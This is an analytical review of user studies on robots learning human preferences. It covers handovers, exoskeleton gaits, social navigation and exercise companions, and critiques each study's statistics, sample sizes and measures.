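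Dennler and colleagues randomized and counterbalanced the order of the methods, so that no method would benefit from always coming last, when people had had the most practice. Three methods can come in six different orders, however, and 14 people don't divide evenly among them. (The follow-up instead describes a random pairing of methods and tasks.)

### Scores and tests

CMA-ES-IG had the highest average on all three measures.

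| Method | Ease of use (0–8) | Perceived adaptation (0–8) | Mean rank (0–2, 2 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES-IG | 5.50 | 5.18 | 1.48 |
| CMA-ES | 4.87 | 4.69 | .89 |
| Information gain | 5.13 | 4.48 | .63 |

The midpoint of the questionnaire scales is 4, so participants found teaching moderately easy with every method. An appendix to the follow-up describes the scales as running from 1 to 7, which has the same midpoint. The best and worst methods differ in ease by .63 points, or about two and a half points out of a possible 32 across the four statements.

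Dennler and colleagues compared the methods two at a time with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test ranks each person's difference between the two methods by size, then adds up the ranks separately for the people who favored each method. W is the smaller of the two sums, so a W of 0 means nobody favored the losing method. Hedges' g is the difference between the two methods' averages, measured in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples.

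| Comparison | Ease of use | Perceived adaptation | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES-IG against CMA-ES | W = 5.5, p = .016, g = .56 | W = 15, p = .033, g = .38 | W = 3, p = .022, g = 1.26 |
| CMA-ES-IG against information gain | W = 23, p = .223, g = .29 | W = 5.5, p = .009, g = .41 | W = 0, p = .009, g = 1.75 |
| CMA-ES against information gain | W = 28.5, p = .434 | W = 41.5, p = .797 | W = 15.5, p = .438 |

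CMA-ES-IG was significantly better than plain CMA-ES on all three measures. It was significantly better than information gain on perceived adaptation and rank, but not on ease of use. The abstract of the 2024 paper says that users found the algorithm easier to use than previous approaches, but the difference was significant only against plain CMA-ES.

The effect sizes are much larger for the ranks than for the questionnaire scores. A small preference shared by most participants is enough to produce a large effect on a three-position scale, so the larger effects don't mean that participants felt strongly about the difference.

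The tests appear to use one averaged score per participant for each measure, as they should. If the two robots' scores had counted as separate observations, a W of 15 would give a p-value far below .001.

Neither paper mentions a correction for the number of tests. The follow-up predicts four of the nine results: higher adaptation than information gain, greater ease than CMA-ES, and a better rank than both. All four would remain significant after a Holm correction, which sets a stricter threshold for the smallest p-values. These hypotheses first appear in the follow-up, after the results were public, although they follow naturally from the algorithm's design. If the correction covers all nine comparisons, at most two results remain significant, the advantages over information gain in adaptation and rank, and only with the slightly lower p-values in the follow-up's appendix.

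### Distinct options, improving options or both

CMA-ES-IG is meant to show motions that are both distinct and improving, while information gain offers only distinct ones and plain CMA-ES only improving ones. Dennler and colleagues think people rated CMA-ES-IG as more adaptive than information gain because they could watch the robot's behavior move toward what they wanted. They think people rated it easier than plain CMA-ES because the options differed more. CMA-ES-IG and information gain did not differ significantly in ease, so they conclude that variety is the main thing that makes motions easy to rank.

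If that were right, information gain should also have been easier to use than plain CMA-ES. Its average rating was .26 points higher, but the difference was not significant. And if visible improvement makes a robot seem adaptive, plain CMA-ES should have scored higher on adaptation than information gain. It scored .21 points higher, but that difference was not significant either. Only the method that combined the two properties stood out. People may need both, or each may have a real effect that was too small for this study to detect.

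With 14 participants, a paired test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is at least about .8 times the standard deviation of the individual differences. The test would often miss a smaller difference, so the p-value of .223 for ease doesn't show that CMA-ES-IG and information gain are equally easy to use.

Dennler and colleagues suggest that plain CMA-ES scored lower on adaptation than CMA-ES-IG because people made mistakes when ranking similar motions, and these mistakes sent the search in the wrong direction. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't measure mistakes. They could have shown some queries twice to see whether people gave the same ranking. They could also have asked people whether they could tell the three motions apart, as Bıyık and colleagues did in 2019. The software spread the motions out in the feature space, but it is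 an assumption that people saw them as more distinct.

### One average for two robots

Because the sample was small, Dennler and colleagues combined the scores from the arm and Blossom before testing them. This gives a steadier average but removes the comparison between robots that makes the study unusual. CMA-ES-IG scored .63 points higher than plain CMA-ES on ease, but the advantage could have been .63 points on both robots, or 1.26 points on one and zero on the other. The study therefore can't show whether the method works equally well for physical and social tasks.

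One might expect a difference between the two tasks because people may find it harder to judge consistently whether a movement of Blossom's head looks sad than whether a cup arrives at a comfortable height and angle. The gestures also had more features, and because they were shorter, participants had time to rank more of them.

The ranks are weak evidence that some people's preferences depended on the robot. The test leaves out anyone whose difference between two methods is zero. If all 14 participants had ranked CMA-ES-IG above information gain, a W of 0 would have given a p-value of about .001 or lower. The reported p-value of .009 suggests that only eight or nine people had a nonzero difference. Nine fits best because it also gives the .004 in the follow-up's appendix, if the two papers calculated the p-value from the same W in different ways.

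That leaves about five participants. Nobody could give two methods the same rank for one robot, so a person's average difference could be zero only if they preferred CMA-ES-IG on one robot and information gain on the other, by the same number of places. Up to five of the 14 may have reversed their preference in this way, though missing data could explain some of these cases instead. The mean ranks can't come from the 28 rankings that 14 people would give for two robots, but they fit 27 rankings exactly, with totals of 40, 24 and 17. Separate results for the arm and Blossom would show how many people reversed their preference, and the researchers could calculate these because every participant used both robots.

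### Whether the robots learned the right preferences

The study measured how people experienced the teaching but not how accurately the robots had learned, which the researchers could have checked indirectly. The interface already had access to the participant's favorite motion and the robot's predicted best. If participants had chosen between the two at the end of each session, without knowing which was which, their choices would have shown whether the prediction was at least as good as the best motion they had seen. For Blossom, the researchers could also have shown the learned gestures to other people and asked which emotion each one expressed.

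Assigning participants a preference to teach allows a more direct check. Tung and colleagues did this in a tabletop task and a navigation task, and calculated the correlation between the learned and assigned rewards. Merker and colleagues showed participants three example trajectories chosen under the assigned reward before the first query, so that people didn't have to rely on a verbal description alone. Both teams could then see whether the method people found easier also taught the robot more.

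The missing measure matters because information gain had been more accurate than CMA-ES-IG in the simulations with 4 and 8 features. Participants may therefore have preferred a method that learned their preferences slightly less accurately. It is hard to guess how much accuracy was lost, if any, because the simulated people made 30 rankings of four motions each, while the participants ranked three at a time and had time for far fewer rankings.

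The questionnaire can't fill this gap, because perceived adaptation can be low even if the robot has learned a great deal. The ease-of-use statement about getting the robot to do what one wants is closer to a measure of success, but the papers report only the average of all four statements.

### Who took part

The participants were between 19 and 32 years old, with a median age of 24. Six were women, five men and three nonbinary. Each received a 10-dollar gift card. The follow-up calls them a convenience sample of university students and acknowledges that they may not represent the people who would use assistive robots.

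The follow-up's abstract also says that non-expert users prefer CMA-ES-IG. Neither paper reports how much experience the participants had with robots, so it's unclear how many were non-experts. The participants were probably used to dragging things on a screen, which would have made this interface easier for them than for many older people.

Some of the people who could benefit most from a robot arm have limited use of their hands and may find the interface difficult or impossible to use, because each ranking requires several clicks and three drags. Dennler and colleagues call for studies with people who have motor impairments, using gaze trackers, voice commands or sip-and-puff devices, which a person controls by breathing through a tube. These devices can be slower and produce more errors than a mouse, so a person might complete only a few rankings in five minutes, some with the motions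 in an order they didn't intend. Nobody has yet tested whether CMA-ES-IG would keep its advantage under those conditions.

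## Other user studies in manipulation and wearable robots

In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, by Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013), five people with no connection to the research trained a Baxter, a robot with two seven-joint arms, to move groceries at a checkout. Each person taught it ten tasks of varying difficulty. They could continue until they were satisfied, whereas Dennler and colleagues ended every teaching session after five minutes. Typical checkout preferences are to keep an egg carton upright and close to the counter, and to keep a knife well away from people.

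### Re-ranking and correcting a Baxter

For each task, the robot planned a set of trajectories and sorted them by its current estimate of the person's reward function. The person watched them in a simulator, starting at the top of the list, and clicked on the first one that was better than the top one. The robot then changed its preference weights by a simple rule:

new weights = old weights + features of the clicked trajectory − features of the top trajectory.

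Suppose the robot in the earlier handover example starts with a weight of 1 for speed and 0 for clearance. It ranks the fast, close handover (speed 2, clearance 0) first, the middle one (1, 1) second and the slow, wide arc (0, 2) third. A person who cares only about clearance clicks the middle one. The new weights are (1, 0) + (1, 1) − (2, 0) = (0, 1), so the wide arc moves to the top, although the person never watched it.

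The rule doesn't track the robot's uncertainty, model careless clicks, or use the trajectories that the person watched but didn't choose. But Jain and colleagues prove that it works with imperfect feedback, as long as each click closes, on average, at least a fixed fraction of the gap between the top trajectory and the best possible one. In the example, the three handovers are worth 0, 1 and 2 to the person, so the click closes half the gap. The guaranteed limit on average regret shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The guarantee means little after only five or so rounds, so the evidence that the rule works has to come from user studies.

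People could also correct the arm by hand. When someone holds Baxter's wrist, the motors cancel the arm's weight, so the person can push the arm into a better position at one point along the trajectory. On average, people re-ranked about three times and made two corrections per task, which took 5.5 minutes, or roughly a minute per piece of feedback.

Users mostly re-ranked on the easier tasks and made more corrections as the tasks got harder. Re-ranking helps only if the list contains a trajectory better than the top one. On a hard task, all the trajectories may be bad but correctly ordered, so the user has no better one to choose. A correction gives the robot a position that its planner hadn't found. It is also quicker for fixing a trajectory that is good except for one small error.

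In the journal version, *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) conjecture from these counts that re-ranking is easier than correcting the arm. The counts could also mean that a single correction achieves more than a single re-ranking does. Neither paper reports a questionnaire on ease or workload, so the only usability measures are the amount of feedback and the time it took.

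### Whose trajectories people liked

After training, people rated trajectories from 1 to 5. A person's self-score is their average rating of the trajectories they had taught, and their cross-score is their average rating of the trajectories the others had taught.

| Person | Re-rankings per task | Corrections per task | Minutes per task | Self-score | Cross-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | 3.3 | 7.8 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
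| 2 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 3.3 |

Jain and colleagues report an average difference of .6 between the scores people gave their own results and those they gave other people's, and conclude that preferences varied only marginally. The .6 matches the table only if every difference counts as positive, but persons 1 and 4 liked other people's results better than their own. The average self-score was 3.8 and the average cross-score about 3.6, so people gained only about .2 points by having taught the robot themselves.

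One explanation is that people mostly agree about groceries, since hardly anyone wants eggs tipped over. In that case, a single well-trained robot could serve most customers. Another explanation is that some people taught less well than others. Person 4 was supposed to continue until satisfied with each result but later gave those results an average of only 3.0, so being ready to stop is evidently a weak sign of success. The papers also don't report whether people knew which trajectories were their own, and that knowledge could have raised the self-scores.

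The journal version reports the same five people and adds two who taught household chores to a PR2, another two-armed robot. The PR2 has no mode for moving the arm freely by hand, so these two corrected its position by dragging markers on a screen. Both already knew the robotics software that displayed the markers. Their self-scores were 3.5 and 4.1, and their cross-scores were 3.6 and 4.1. Jain and colleagues observed that correcting an arm on a screen was harder than moving it by hand.

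All seven users were undergraduates. The journal version calls them non-experts, but it defines an expert as someone who can demonstrate the best possible trajectory. A non-expert in this sense could still know a lot about robots, so the study provides little evidence about people who have never used one.

The journal version adds two results from 3,400 trajectories rated by experts. On the checkout task, the robot learned more slowly when simulated users chose the best of five random trajectories than when they chose from its own top-ranked ones. What the robot learned also carried over to other tasks, because its features describe objects by properties such as fragile, sharp or hot, so feedback on one fragile object can inform how it moves another. On tasks with new objects or surroundings, a robot with earlier training ranked trajectories better at first, although an untrained one caught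 up after enough feedback. The features that Dennler and colleagues learned for handovers can't transfer in this way.

### Changing the scene as well as the motion

Jain and colleagues' robot had to find informative trajectories in whatever scene it was given. CRED, the method of Tung and colleagues, also changes the scene. For example, a robot might have to move a coffee cup across a table that holds a laptop. If the laptop is at the edge, the shortest path avoids it, and the robot can't learn how long a detour the person would accept. If the laptop is in the middle, the direct path might have a length of 10, with three points over the laptop, and the detour a length of 14. With a cost of 1 per unit of length, a person who assigns a cost of 2 to each point over electronics would prefer the detour, which has a total cost of 14 rather than 16. A person who assigns a cost of 1 to each point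 would prefer the direct path, which has a total cost of 13.

CRED searches for such layouts automatically. It proposes an arrangement of objects, finds the best trajectory for each of several plausible sets of weights, and calculates the information gain of every pair of trajectories. It uses these values to propose a more promising arrangement, then shows the person the most informative pair it has found. For a delivery robot crossing a town, it changes the surfaces of the streets, for example from grass to asphalt.

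The study, from March 2026, had 25 participants aged 20 to 39 from a university campus. Each tried three methods on both tasks, answering six pairwise comparisons per task with each method. They saw each trajectory as arrows drawn over a simulated scene. The goal was to keep the coffee away from electronics in the table task and to avoid asphalt roads in the town task. For the town task, participants also learned that routes over grass might use more energy.

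One comparison method showed random movements in random scenes, and the other kept the scene fixed and showed variations on the movement the robot currently estimated to be best. The table gives medians. Reward accuracy is the correlation between the learned and assigned rewards, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Measure | CRED | Random movements | Variations on the current best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward accuracy, tabletop | .97 | .75 | .51 |
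| Reward accuracy, navigation | .78 | .57 | .38 |
| Easy to choose (1–7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| NASA-TLX workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

CRED was significantly better than the other two methods after correction for multiple tests, with one exception. On the tabletop task, it was not significantly more accurate than random movements, despite the large gap between the medians. Tung and colleagues noticed outliers for both CRED and random movements on that task.

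The method that varied the current best failed badly for some people. On the tabletop task, the middle half of its accuracy scores spanned .88. These scores are correlations, which cannot exceed 1, so at least a quarter of participants must have scored .12 or less, meaning they taught the robot almost nothing.

Results from simulated people can be misleading. In simulation, random movements had been competitive with CRED on the navigation task, partly because their routes did not have to reach the destination and could therefore differ more, but real people found these routes hard to interpret.

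Participants taught the robot an assigned goal rather than their own preferences, and the study is an imperfect test even of that. The instructions described the goal in words, but the researchers scored the answers against exact weights, such as −5 for asphalt, −2 for grass and −1 for path length. A participant who followed the instructions but disliked grass slightly less than the weights implied could lower the robot's accuracy score.

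The study also can't show how much people benefit from the changes to the scene, because participants never tried CRED without them. In simulation, that version learned more slowly or less accurately. Tung and colleagues write in their introduction that participants expressed a stronger preference for CRED, but the only opinions they report are the ease rating and the workload score. Arrows on a picture also can't convey whether a motion is jerky or too fast, so they are better suited to learning which routes people prefer than how people want the robot to move.

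### Walking in an exoskeleton

Someone wearing a robot has to judge its motion by feel. Atalante, a lower-body exoskeleton made by Wandercraft, moves the wearer's legs with 12 motorized joints. Because walking in it takes no effort, researchers can't use the wearer's energy consumption to estimate comfort and have to ask the wearer instead.

In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) had three able-bodied people walk with step lengths between 8 and 18 cm. The researchers chose 15 lengths far enough apart for people to feel the difference. After each walk, the person said whether it was better or worse than the previous one, and could ask for longer or shorter steps. After 20 walks, the robot selected the gaits with the highest, average and lowest estimated reward. Each person tried these gaits in random order and ranked them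 without knowing which was which.

All three rankings matched the robot's estimates, which would happen by chance 1 time in 216. But the robot picked gaits that it predicted would differ a lot, so the test shows that it learned the rough shape of each person's preferences, not that it found the ideal step length. One of the three people repeated the procedure with two pairs of settings (step length and duration, and step length and width), and the rankings again matched the estimates.

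A year later, *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) varied six settings at once: the length, duration, width and height of the steps, and two angles of the pelvis. With ten values for each, there would be a million gaits, too many for the earlier algorithm to consider between walks. The new algorithm, LineCoSpar, draws a line in a random direction through the gait it currently estimates to be best, and considers only the gaits on that line and those it already has feedback about. It then samples a reward function that is plausible given the feedback so far, and has the exoskeleton perform the gait that this function scores highest. Over time, it tries fewer gaits that the person is likely to dislike.

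LineCoSpar assumes only that similar gaits have similar rewards, not that the reward is a weighted sum of features. It can therefore learn that someone prefers medium steps to both short and long ones without an extra feature for that preference.

Six able-bodied volunteers who had never worn an exoskeleton each completed 30 walks, which gave at most 29 comparisons per person. Then, without telling them, the researchers tested the gait the method had selected for each person against four random ones. Four people preferred the selected gait every time, one preferred it three times and one only once. The selected gait was therefore preferred in 20 of 24 comparisons, but random gaits are easy to beat. The method apparently failed for the last person, and the paper doesn't explain why.

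The volunteers' preferences differed more clearly than those of the people who trained the Baxter. Tucker and colleagues compared each person's choices with two measures of balance. A measure that favors static stability, in which the body stays balanced over the feet throughout, predicted every choice of one volunteer and only half the choices of another. A measure that favors dynamic stability, in which the motion itself keeps the walker from falling, predicted 12.5 percent of the first volunteer's choices and all of the other's. (The paper says that the dynamic measure captures the preferences of five of the six. Its own figures for two of those five are 50 and 37.5 percent, no better than guessing.)

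Comparing two gaits doesn't reveal whether a person finds both pleasant or both alarming. This hardly matters when the gaits are shown on a screen, but it does when the person is wearing the robot. *ROIAL* (2020) therefore combines comparisons with categorical ratings of each gait. The algorithm uses both to estimate which gaits the person would find unsafe or uncomfortable, and it looks for informative queries only among the remaining gaits, as *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* explains.

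In an exoskeleton trial with three non-disabled people and four gait settings, the robot usually predicted their ratings to within one category. The two more experienced users seemed to care most about different settings than the least experienced one did. Practice might change what people want from an exoskeleton, although three people are too few to tell.

### Comparing from memory

Dennler and colleagues' participants could replay any of three handovers with a click, but a person in an exoskeleton has to remember how the last gait felt while walking with the next one. Tucker and colleagues report that people had difficulty remembering more than two walks at once, so they asked participants to compare each walk only with the one before it. This also saves time, since 20 walks give 19 comparisons instead of the 10 that separate pairs would give.

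The drawback is that almost every walk is used in two comparisons. If someone stumbles for a reason unrelated to the gait, that gait may lose to both the one before it and the one after it. The model treats the two losses as independent evidence, so it overestimates the probability that the gait is bad.

The order also matters, because the new gait always comes second. First-time wearers may find each walk more comfortable than the last as they get used to the machine, whatever the gait, and tired wearers may find each walk less comfortable. Researchers can shuffle handover options on the screen, but in a chain of walks they can't separate the effect of a gait from the effect of its position unless they repeat earlier gaits later in the session.

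Volunteers in the 2020 study had some protection against these problems because they started and stopped each walk themselves, could repeat a gait before answering, and could say that they had no preference. The algorithm discarded no-preference answers, although Bıyık and colleagues had found in simulations that "about equal" answers are informative.

The session took about two hours, half of it for explaining the procedure and fitting the exoskeleton. The 30 walks took the other hour, or about two minutes each, compared with nine seconds for one of Dennler and colleagues' handovers. Neither study by Tucker and colleagues reports a workload questionnaire, so we have no measurement of how tiring the session was. The researchers also did not measure how often people would give the same answer twice. *ROIAL* leaves a study of the noise in people's ratings to future work.

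Suggestions let people give more information per walk. When someone asks for slightly longer steps, the robot records that they prefer the longer-stepping gait to the one they just tried. In the simulations of Tucker and colleagues, suggestions made learning faster, and the robot chose good gaits after about 20 trials. But the simulated suggestions were always improvements. A real person has to predict how an untried gait will feel, and a newcomer may well be wrong, so the 2019 algorithm can give suggestions less weight than comparisons.

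None of the exoskeleton participants were the device's intended users. Tucker and colleagues expect people with paraplegia to have different preferences. Those with less feeling in their legs would also have to judge a gait by other signs, such as balance or upper-body movement. The trials did not test whether this makes comparisons harder.

### Handshakes, handovers and painting

Comparing by feel is easier when each option is short. In *Learning Human-Robot Handshaking Preferences for Quadruped Robots* (2024), 25 people shook hands with a four-legged robot and made ten choices between two handshakes. Afterward, 76 percent were happy with the handshake the robot had learned and 20 percent were neutral.

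The robot's motion also matched the person's more closely in size and rhythm than random handshakes did. This is a useful check on learning when the true preference weights are unknown, because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the robot. It isn't conclusive, since people may also adjust their own movements to a handshake they like.

People also experience handovers partly by touch, because they have to pull the object from the gripper. Gupte, Suissa and Edan (2023), in *Optometrist's Algorithm for Personalizing Robot-Human Handovers*, adjusted the speed, location and effort of a handover for 30 non-expert users. The algorithm is named after an eye test in which the patient says which of two lenses is clearer. Users found the process engaging and easy, and handovers were more fluent after the adjustment. Some of that gain could come from users getting better with practice at taking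 objects from the robot.

More recent work on physical collaboration often includes preference learning without testing it separately. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover*, trained a robot on 1,000 handovers between people and used preference learning to improve the result. Participants were more comfortable receiving an object from a robot that followed their movements than from one that assumed they were standing still, and the handovers were faster. This comparison supports following the receiver, but it can't show what preference learning contributed or whether the people who supplied the preferences found that task easy.

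Franceschi and Beschi (2023), in *Human Preferences' Optimization in pHRI Collaborative Tasks*, used preferences to tune how strongly and in what way a robot assists a person who is moving something with it. Cella, Ristic and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Painting Combining Preference-Based Optimization and Dynamic Motion Primitives*, applied a similar method to painting, with a mixed group of participants, and report that it reduced the operator's effort in painting. A robot that makes painting easier could still be tedious to teach.

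## Other user studies in social interaction

Researchers who study robots' social behavior depend almost entirely on people's judgments because they have no separate record of task success. Tilting the head to show that the robot is listening works only if the person takes it that way, whereas handing over a cup is useful even if the person dislikes the motion.

Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, note that people tend to settle on a few effective behaviors for functional tasks but differ widely in the signals they want from a robot. In their example of a robot that finds lost items, a dog owner might like it to move erratically, as if following a scent, and bark when it finds something. Someone used to smart devices might prefer it to scan the room methodically and chime.

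The features that matter are also hard to name. An engineer can measure how far a cup is from a laptop, but not how dog-like a movement is. Joint positions don't help much either. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić point out that they are very similar in gestures expressing fear and excitement.

The right behavior also depends on the situation. *StARS* (2026) found that people differ in predictable ways about which robot actions are appropriate in a given scene. In *Time-Varying Preference Bandits for Robot Behavior Personalization*, Kim, Lee and colleagues reject the usual assumption that a person's preferences stay fixed. For example, someone who enjoys the barking robot in the afternoon may hate it during a phone call.

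### Judging a robot in a crowd from above

In 2023, Keselman and colleagues used SortCMA, their version of CMA-ES, to tune a simulated robot that moves through crowds. The simulation replays the recorded paths of real pedestrians. SortCMA adjusted 12 settings of the social forces algorithm, which steers the robot as if its destination attracted it and people repelled it.

The researchers made the pairwise choices themselves, following a goal they had set in advance for each of four scenes. In the Hotel scene, for example, the robot had to wait before crossing and pass behind people when possible. Each tuning run used 165 trajectories.

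They then recruited 150 online participants and focused on the 113 who had watched almost all the videos to the end. Participants first watched videos that marked collisions with pedestrians, and rated how competent each robot seemed and how wary they were of it. They then ranked four robots shown together in one video per scene, without collision markers. The table gives the percentage who ranked the SortCMA robot above each alternative.

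| Scene | Above the default settings | Above settings tuned with a hand-designed formula | Above settings tuned with a learned reward function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 77 | 45 | 87 |
| Zara | 81 | 68 | 91 |
| Univ | 31 | 27 | 55 |
| ETH | 19 | 27 | 64 |

In the ETH scene, 81 percent ranked the default robot above the SortCMA robot, although the SortCMA robot had received better ratings in the same scene. Keselman and colleagues suggest this was because the collision markers were missing. The change from separate videos to a side-by-side ranking may also have contributed. A pedestrian would not need a marker to notice a collision, so the rankings may be a poor guide to what people would want from a robot coming toward them.

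SortCMA tuned the robot toward the researchers' goals, which the viewers may not have shared, so the low rankings don't show that the method failed. The study tested only the final behavior. No physical robot was present, and none of the viewers tried tuning a robot themselves.

Keselman and colleagues also fitted a reward function to the choices they had made during tuning, using all the simulator's metrics as features. The settings that scored best under this function didn't produce the behavior the researchers wanted, and in one case the robot never reached its destination. Metrics such as path length and distance from pedestrians evidently didn't capture what they were looking for.

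### Walking past the robot

Wang, Wang and Min (2022), in *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, tested their robot with people who shared a space with it. Before that, ten students and professionals in robotics compared pairs of simulated clips, each about 15 seconds long. They gave 1,500 answers for the main method, which covers about 12.5 hours of video. A neural network learned from these answers to score the robot's behavior, and the robot then practiced in simulation to raise its score. Because the network combined everyone's answers, the robot learned a shared standard of good manners rather than one person's preferences.

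Untrained robots wander, which gives raters little to compare. The researchers therefore added 500 demonstrations in which they steered the robot by keyboard, and they rewarded the robot for exploring unfamiliar situations. In simulations with ten pedestrians, the robot spent 2.5 percent of the time within 30 cm of someone, compared with 4.3 percent for a version without these additions and 17.2 percent for SARL, an existing method with a hand-designed reward. The comparison with SARL is somewhat unfair because its reward penalized only distances below 20 cm.

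Ten participants, with an average age of 22, then walked toward assigned destinations in a 23-by-16-meter space while a physical robot crossed it. They rated three versions of the robot for comfort and naturalness without knowing which was which. Wang and colleagues split the ratings by whether the participant had spent more than two seconds within 60 cm of the robot. Participants who had come that close found the main method more comfortable. The others tended to rate all three versions near the middle of the scale for comfort, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a lack of direct experience.

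The two groups gave more similar ratings for naturalness, because the robot's sudden stops made noises that people noticed from farther away. Some of these stops may have come from a safety rule that halted the robot whenever its software called for a turn of more than 90 degrees. The paper reports no significance tests for the ratings and doesn't assess how easy the 1,500 comparisons were to make.

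Even people in the same room as the robot apparently had to come close to it to judge how comfortable it was to be around. People ranking clips on a screen have even less information, though they may still be able to tell whether a motion looks natural. *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (2025) addresses this problem by having people compare recorded robot paths near a person, either in virtual reality or on a flat screen.

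Other recent work on navigation also collects people's judgments without having them meet the robot. *SPLC* (2026) applies preference learning to crowds. For *HALO* (2025), people answered yes-or-no questions about the view from the robot's camera, such as whether the robot could turn left. That view doesn't show how the robot looks to a passerby. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026), participants looked at pictures of indoor scenes, described their preferences in words, and judged the rules that a language model derived from those descriptions. The robot didn't act on those rules during the user study.

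Approach distance is especially hard to judge from a picture. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* asked people with paralysis to judge from videos how close a robot should come, how fast it should move and how often it should notify them. *SensHRPS* (2025) instead had people meet Ameca, a tall humanoid robot, at controlled distances and looked for signs of comfort in their gaze. If gaze is a reliable sign of comfort, a robot could adjust its distance during a conversation without asking for a ranking.

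### Choosing exercises with a robot companion

People can also rank activities they do with a robot. Schneider and Kummert (2017), in *Exploring Embodiment and Dueling Bandits for Preference Adaptation in Human-Robot Interaction*, wanted an exercise companion to learn whether someone prefers strength, cardio, endurance, stretching or relaxation exercises.

They used a dueling bandit, a type of algorithm named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. An ordinary bandit algorithm repeatedly picks an option and learns from a numerical reward, dividing its picks between options it knows little about and the best one so far. A dueling bandit picks two options at a time, and the person says which is better. It keeps a table of the estimated probability that each option beats each of the others.

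This method needs no features, but it can't predict how a person will judge an option they haven't seen. It also becomes impractical with many options. Five categories form 10 pairs, but the 1,500 gestures prepared for Blossom, the tabletop robot that Dennler and colleagues used, would form more than 1.1 million.

The 53 participants each made 20 comparisons in about ten minutes. They compared the names of exercises rather than anything the robot did. Eighteen people used only a screen, 18 also saw a virtual version of the small humanoid robot Nao, and 17 had a real Nao beside the screen. In both robot conditions, Nao read the text aloud.

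Average satisfaction with the learned ranking was 3.3 out of 5 with the screen alone, 3.7 with the virtual robot and 3.9 with the real one, but the differences were not significant. The learned rankings were closer to people's own rankings than random ones were. However, participants gave their own ranking only if they were dissatisfied with the learned one. For everyone else, the learned ranking apparently counted as the true ranking, which made the algorithm look more accurate.

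Schneider and Kummert also used the System Usability Scale. Participants rated the system significantly more usable with the virtual Nao than with the screen alone, although they made the same kind of comparisons with the same buttons. A usability score can therefore reflect how much people like having a robot there, as well as how easy the teaching is.

In a follow-up published in 2021, 40 people, mostly students who were new to robots, exercised with a real Nao robot for 50 to 60 minutes. For half of them, the robot led the session. It did two exercises with the person, asked which one they preferred, and used the answer to choose the next two. The other half chose every exercise category themselves. An experimenter typed in people's spoken answers because Nao's speech recognition was too unreliable.

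People rated the robot as more competent (6.55 compared with 5.40 on a nine-point scale, p = .02) and warmer (p = .02) when it led and learned from comparisons. They also reported a stronger working alliance with it (p = .003), but usability scores did not differ significantly (p = .35). Part of the difference in alliance may come from the end of the session, when the robot that led told people which preferences it had learned, because one of the alliance statements was about gaining a new view of one's exercise preferences.

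After seven comparisons, the robot ranked the person's favorite category first for 13 of the 20 people it led. Guessing would have been right for about four. In one failure, the person's favorite category had come up only once. In another, the person's answers during the session contradicted the ranking they gave afterward.

Such contradictions are not necessarily due to carelessness. Of 15 people interviewed after a robot-led session, ten said they had answered based on how much they enjoyed the exercises at the time, and only three based on their usual preferences. People who compare names have only their usual preferences to go by, so the two studies may have measured different things. Comparing two completed exercises also took about seven minutes, compared with about 30 seconds for names.

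People also don't always benefit most from the behavior they prefer. In research on another robot exercise coach, people did not always perform best with the feedback style they said they preferred.

### Learning features from what people try out

Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić address the problem of unnamed features by recording which behaviors people choose to try. They had 25 university students design four signals for Kuri, a small wheeled home robot that looked for items in a room. The signals meant that the robot was ready, was searching, had the item in its backpack, or had found it but needed help. Each signal combined a video on Kuri's screen, a sound and a head movement.

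Participants could teach the robot by choosing their favorite behavior from sets of three or by browsing up to a hundred at a time and trying any of them on the robot. On average, they spent 654 seconds browsing, during which they tried about 73 behaviors at 9 seconds each, and 415 seconds answering about 15 sets of three at 27 seconds each. They therefore wanted to browse as well as compare, at least while they were still finding out what the robot could do.

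The algorithm divides each list into behaviors the person tried and behaviors they ignored. It then takes two behaviors from one group, A and B, and one from the other, C, and calculates

loss = max(d(A, B) − d(A, C) + α, 0),

where d is the squared distance between two behaviors' features and α is a margin. Suppose that A and B are sounds the person tried, C is one they ignored, and α is .1. If d(A, B) is 1 and d(A, C) is .5, the loss is .6, and training changes the features to bring A and B closer together and move C away. Once d(A, C) reaches 1.1, the loss is 0.

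The algorithm applies the same rule to ignored behaviors and makes their features more similar, although people may ignore two behaviors for unrelated reasons. It also counts behaviors that people tried only out of curiosity. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić argue that these choices are still useful because they can reflect what other people will like.

To test this, they had 42 new participants each rank five behaviors ten times. The participants rated their familiarity with robotics at a median of 3 out of 9. For videos and sounds, the best features learned from exploration predicted people's choices better than features from an autoencoder. For head movements, the kind of behavior closest to a gesture, no differences were significant after correction for multiple tests. A network with random weights did about as well as the best methods.

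The new features did better when the robot had to estimate preference weights. Methods that used exploration came first in 13 of 15 combinations of behavior type and number of features. This test relied on the approximation that a person's true weights point in the same direction as the features of their favorite behavior.

Adding autoencoder training to the new method often helped with videos and sounds but could make learning worse for head movements. The authors' explanation is that exploration separates gestures such as fear and excitement, while the autoencoder draws them together.

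Everyone managed to design signals they liked, and the first 25 participants also used theirs. While they worked on a word puzzle, an experimenter steered Kuri to help them find three objects labeled with missing words. Participants then completed the System Usability Scale and an interview, but the paper reports neither the scores nor the interviews. It evaluates the features, but not how easy the teaching was or how well the signals worked in use.

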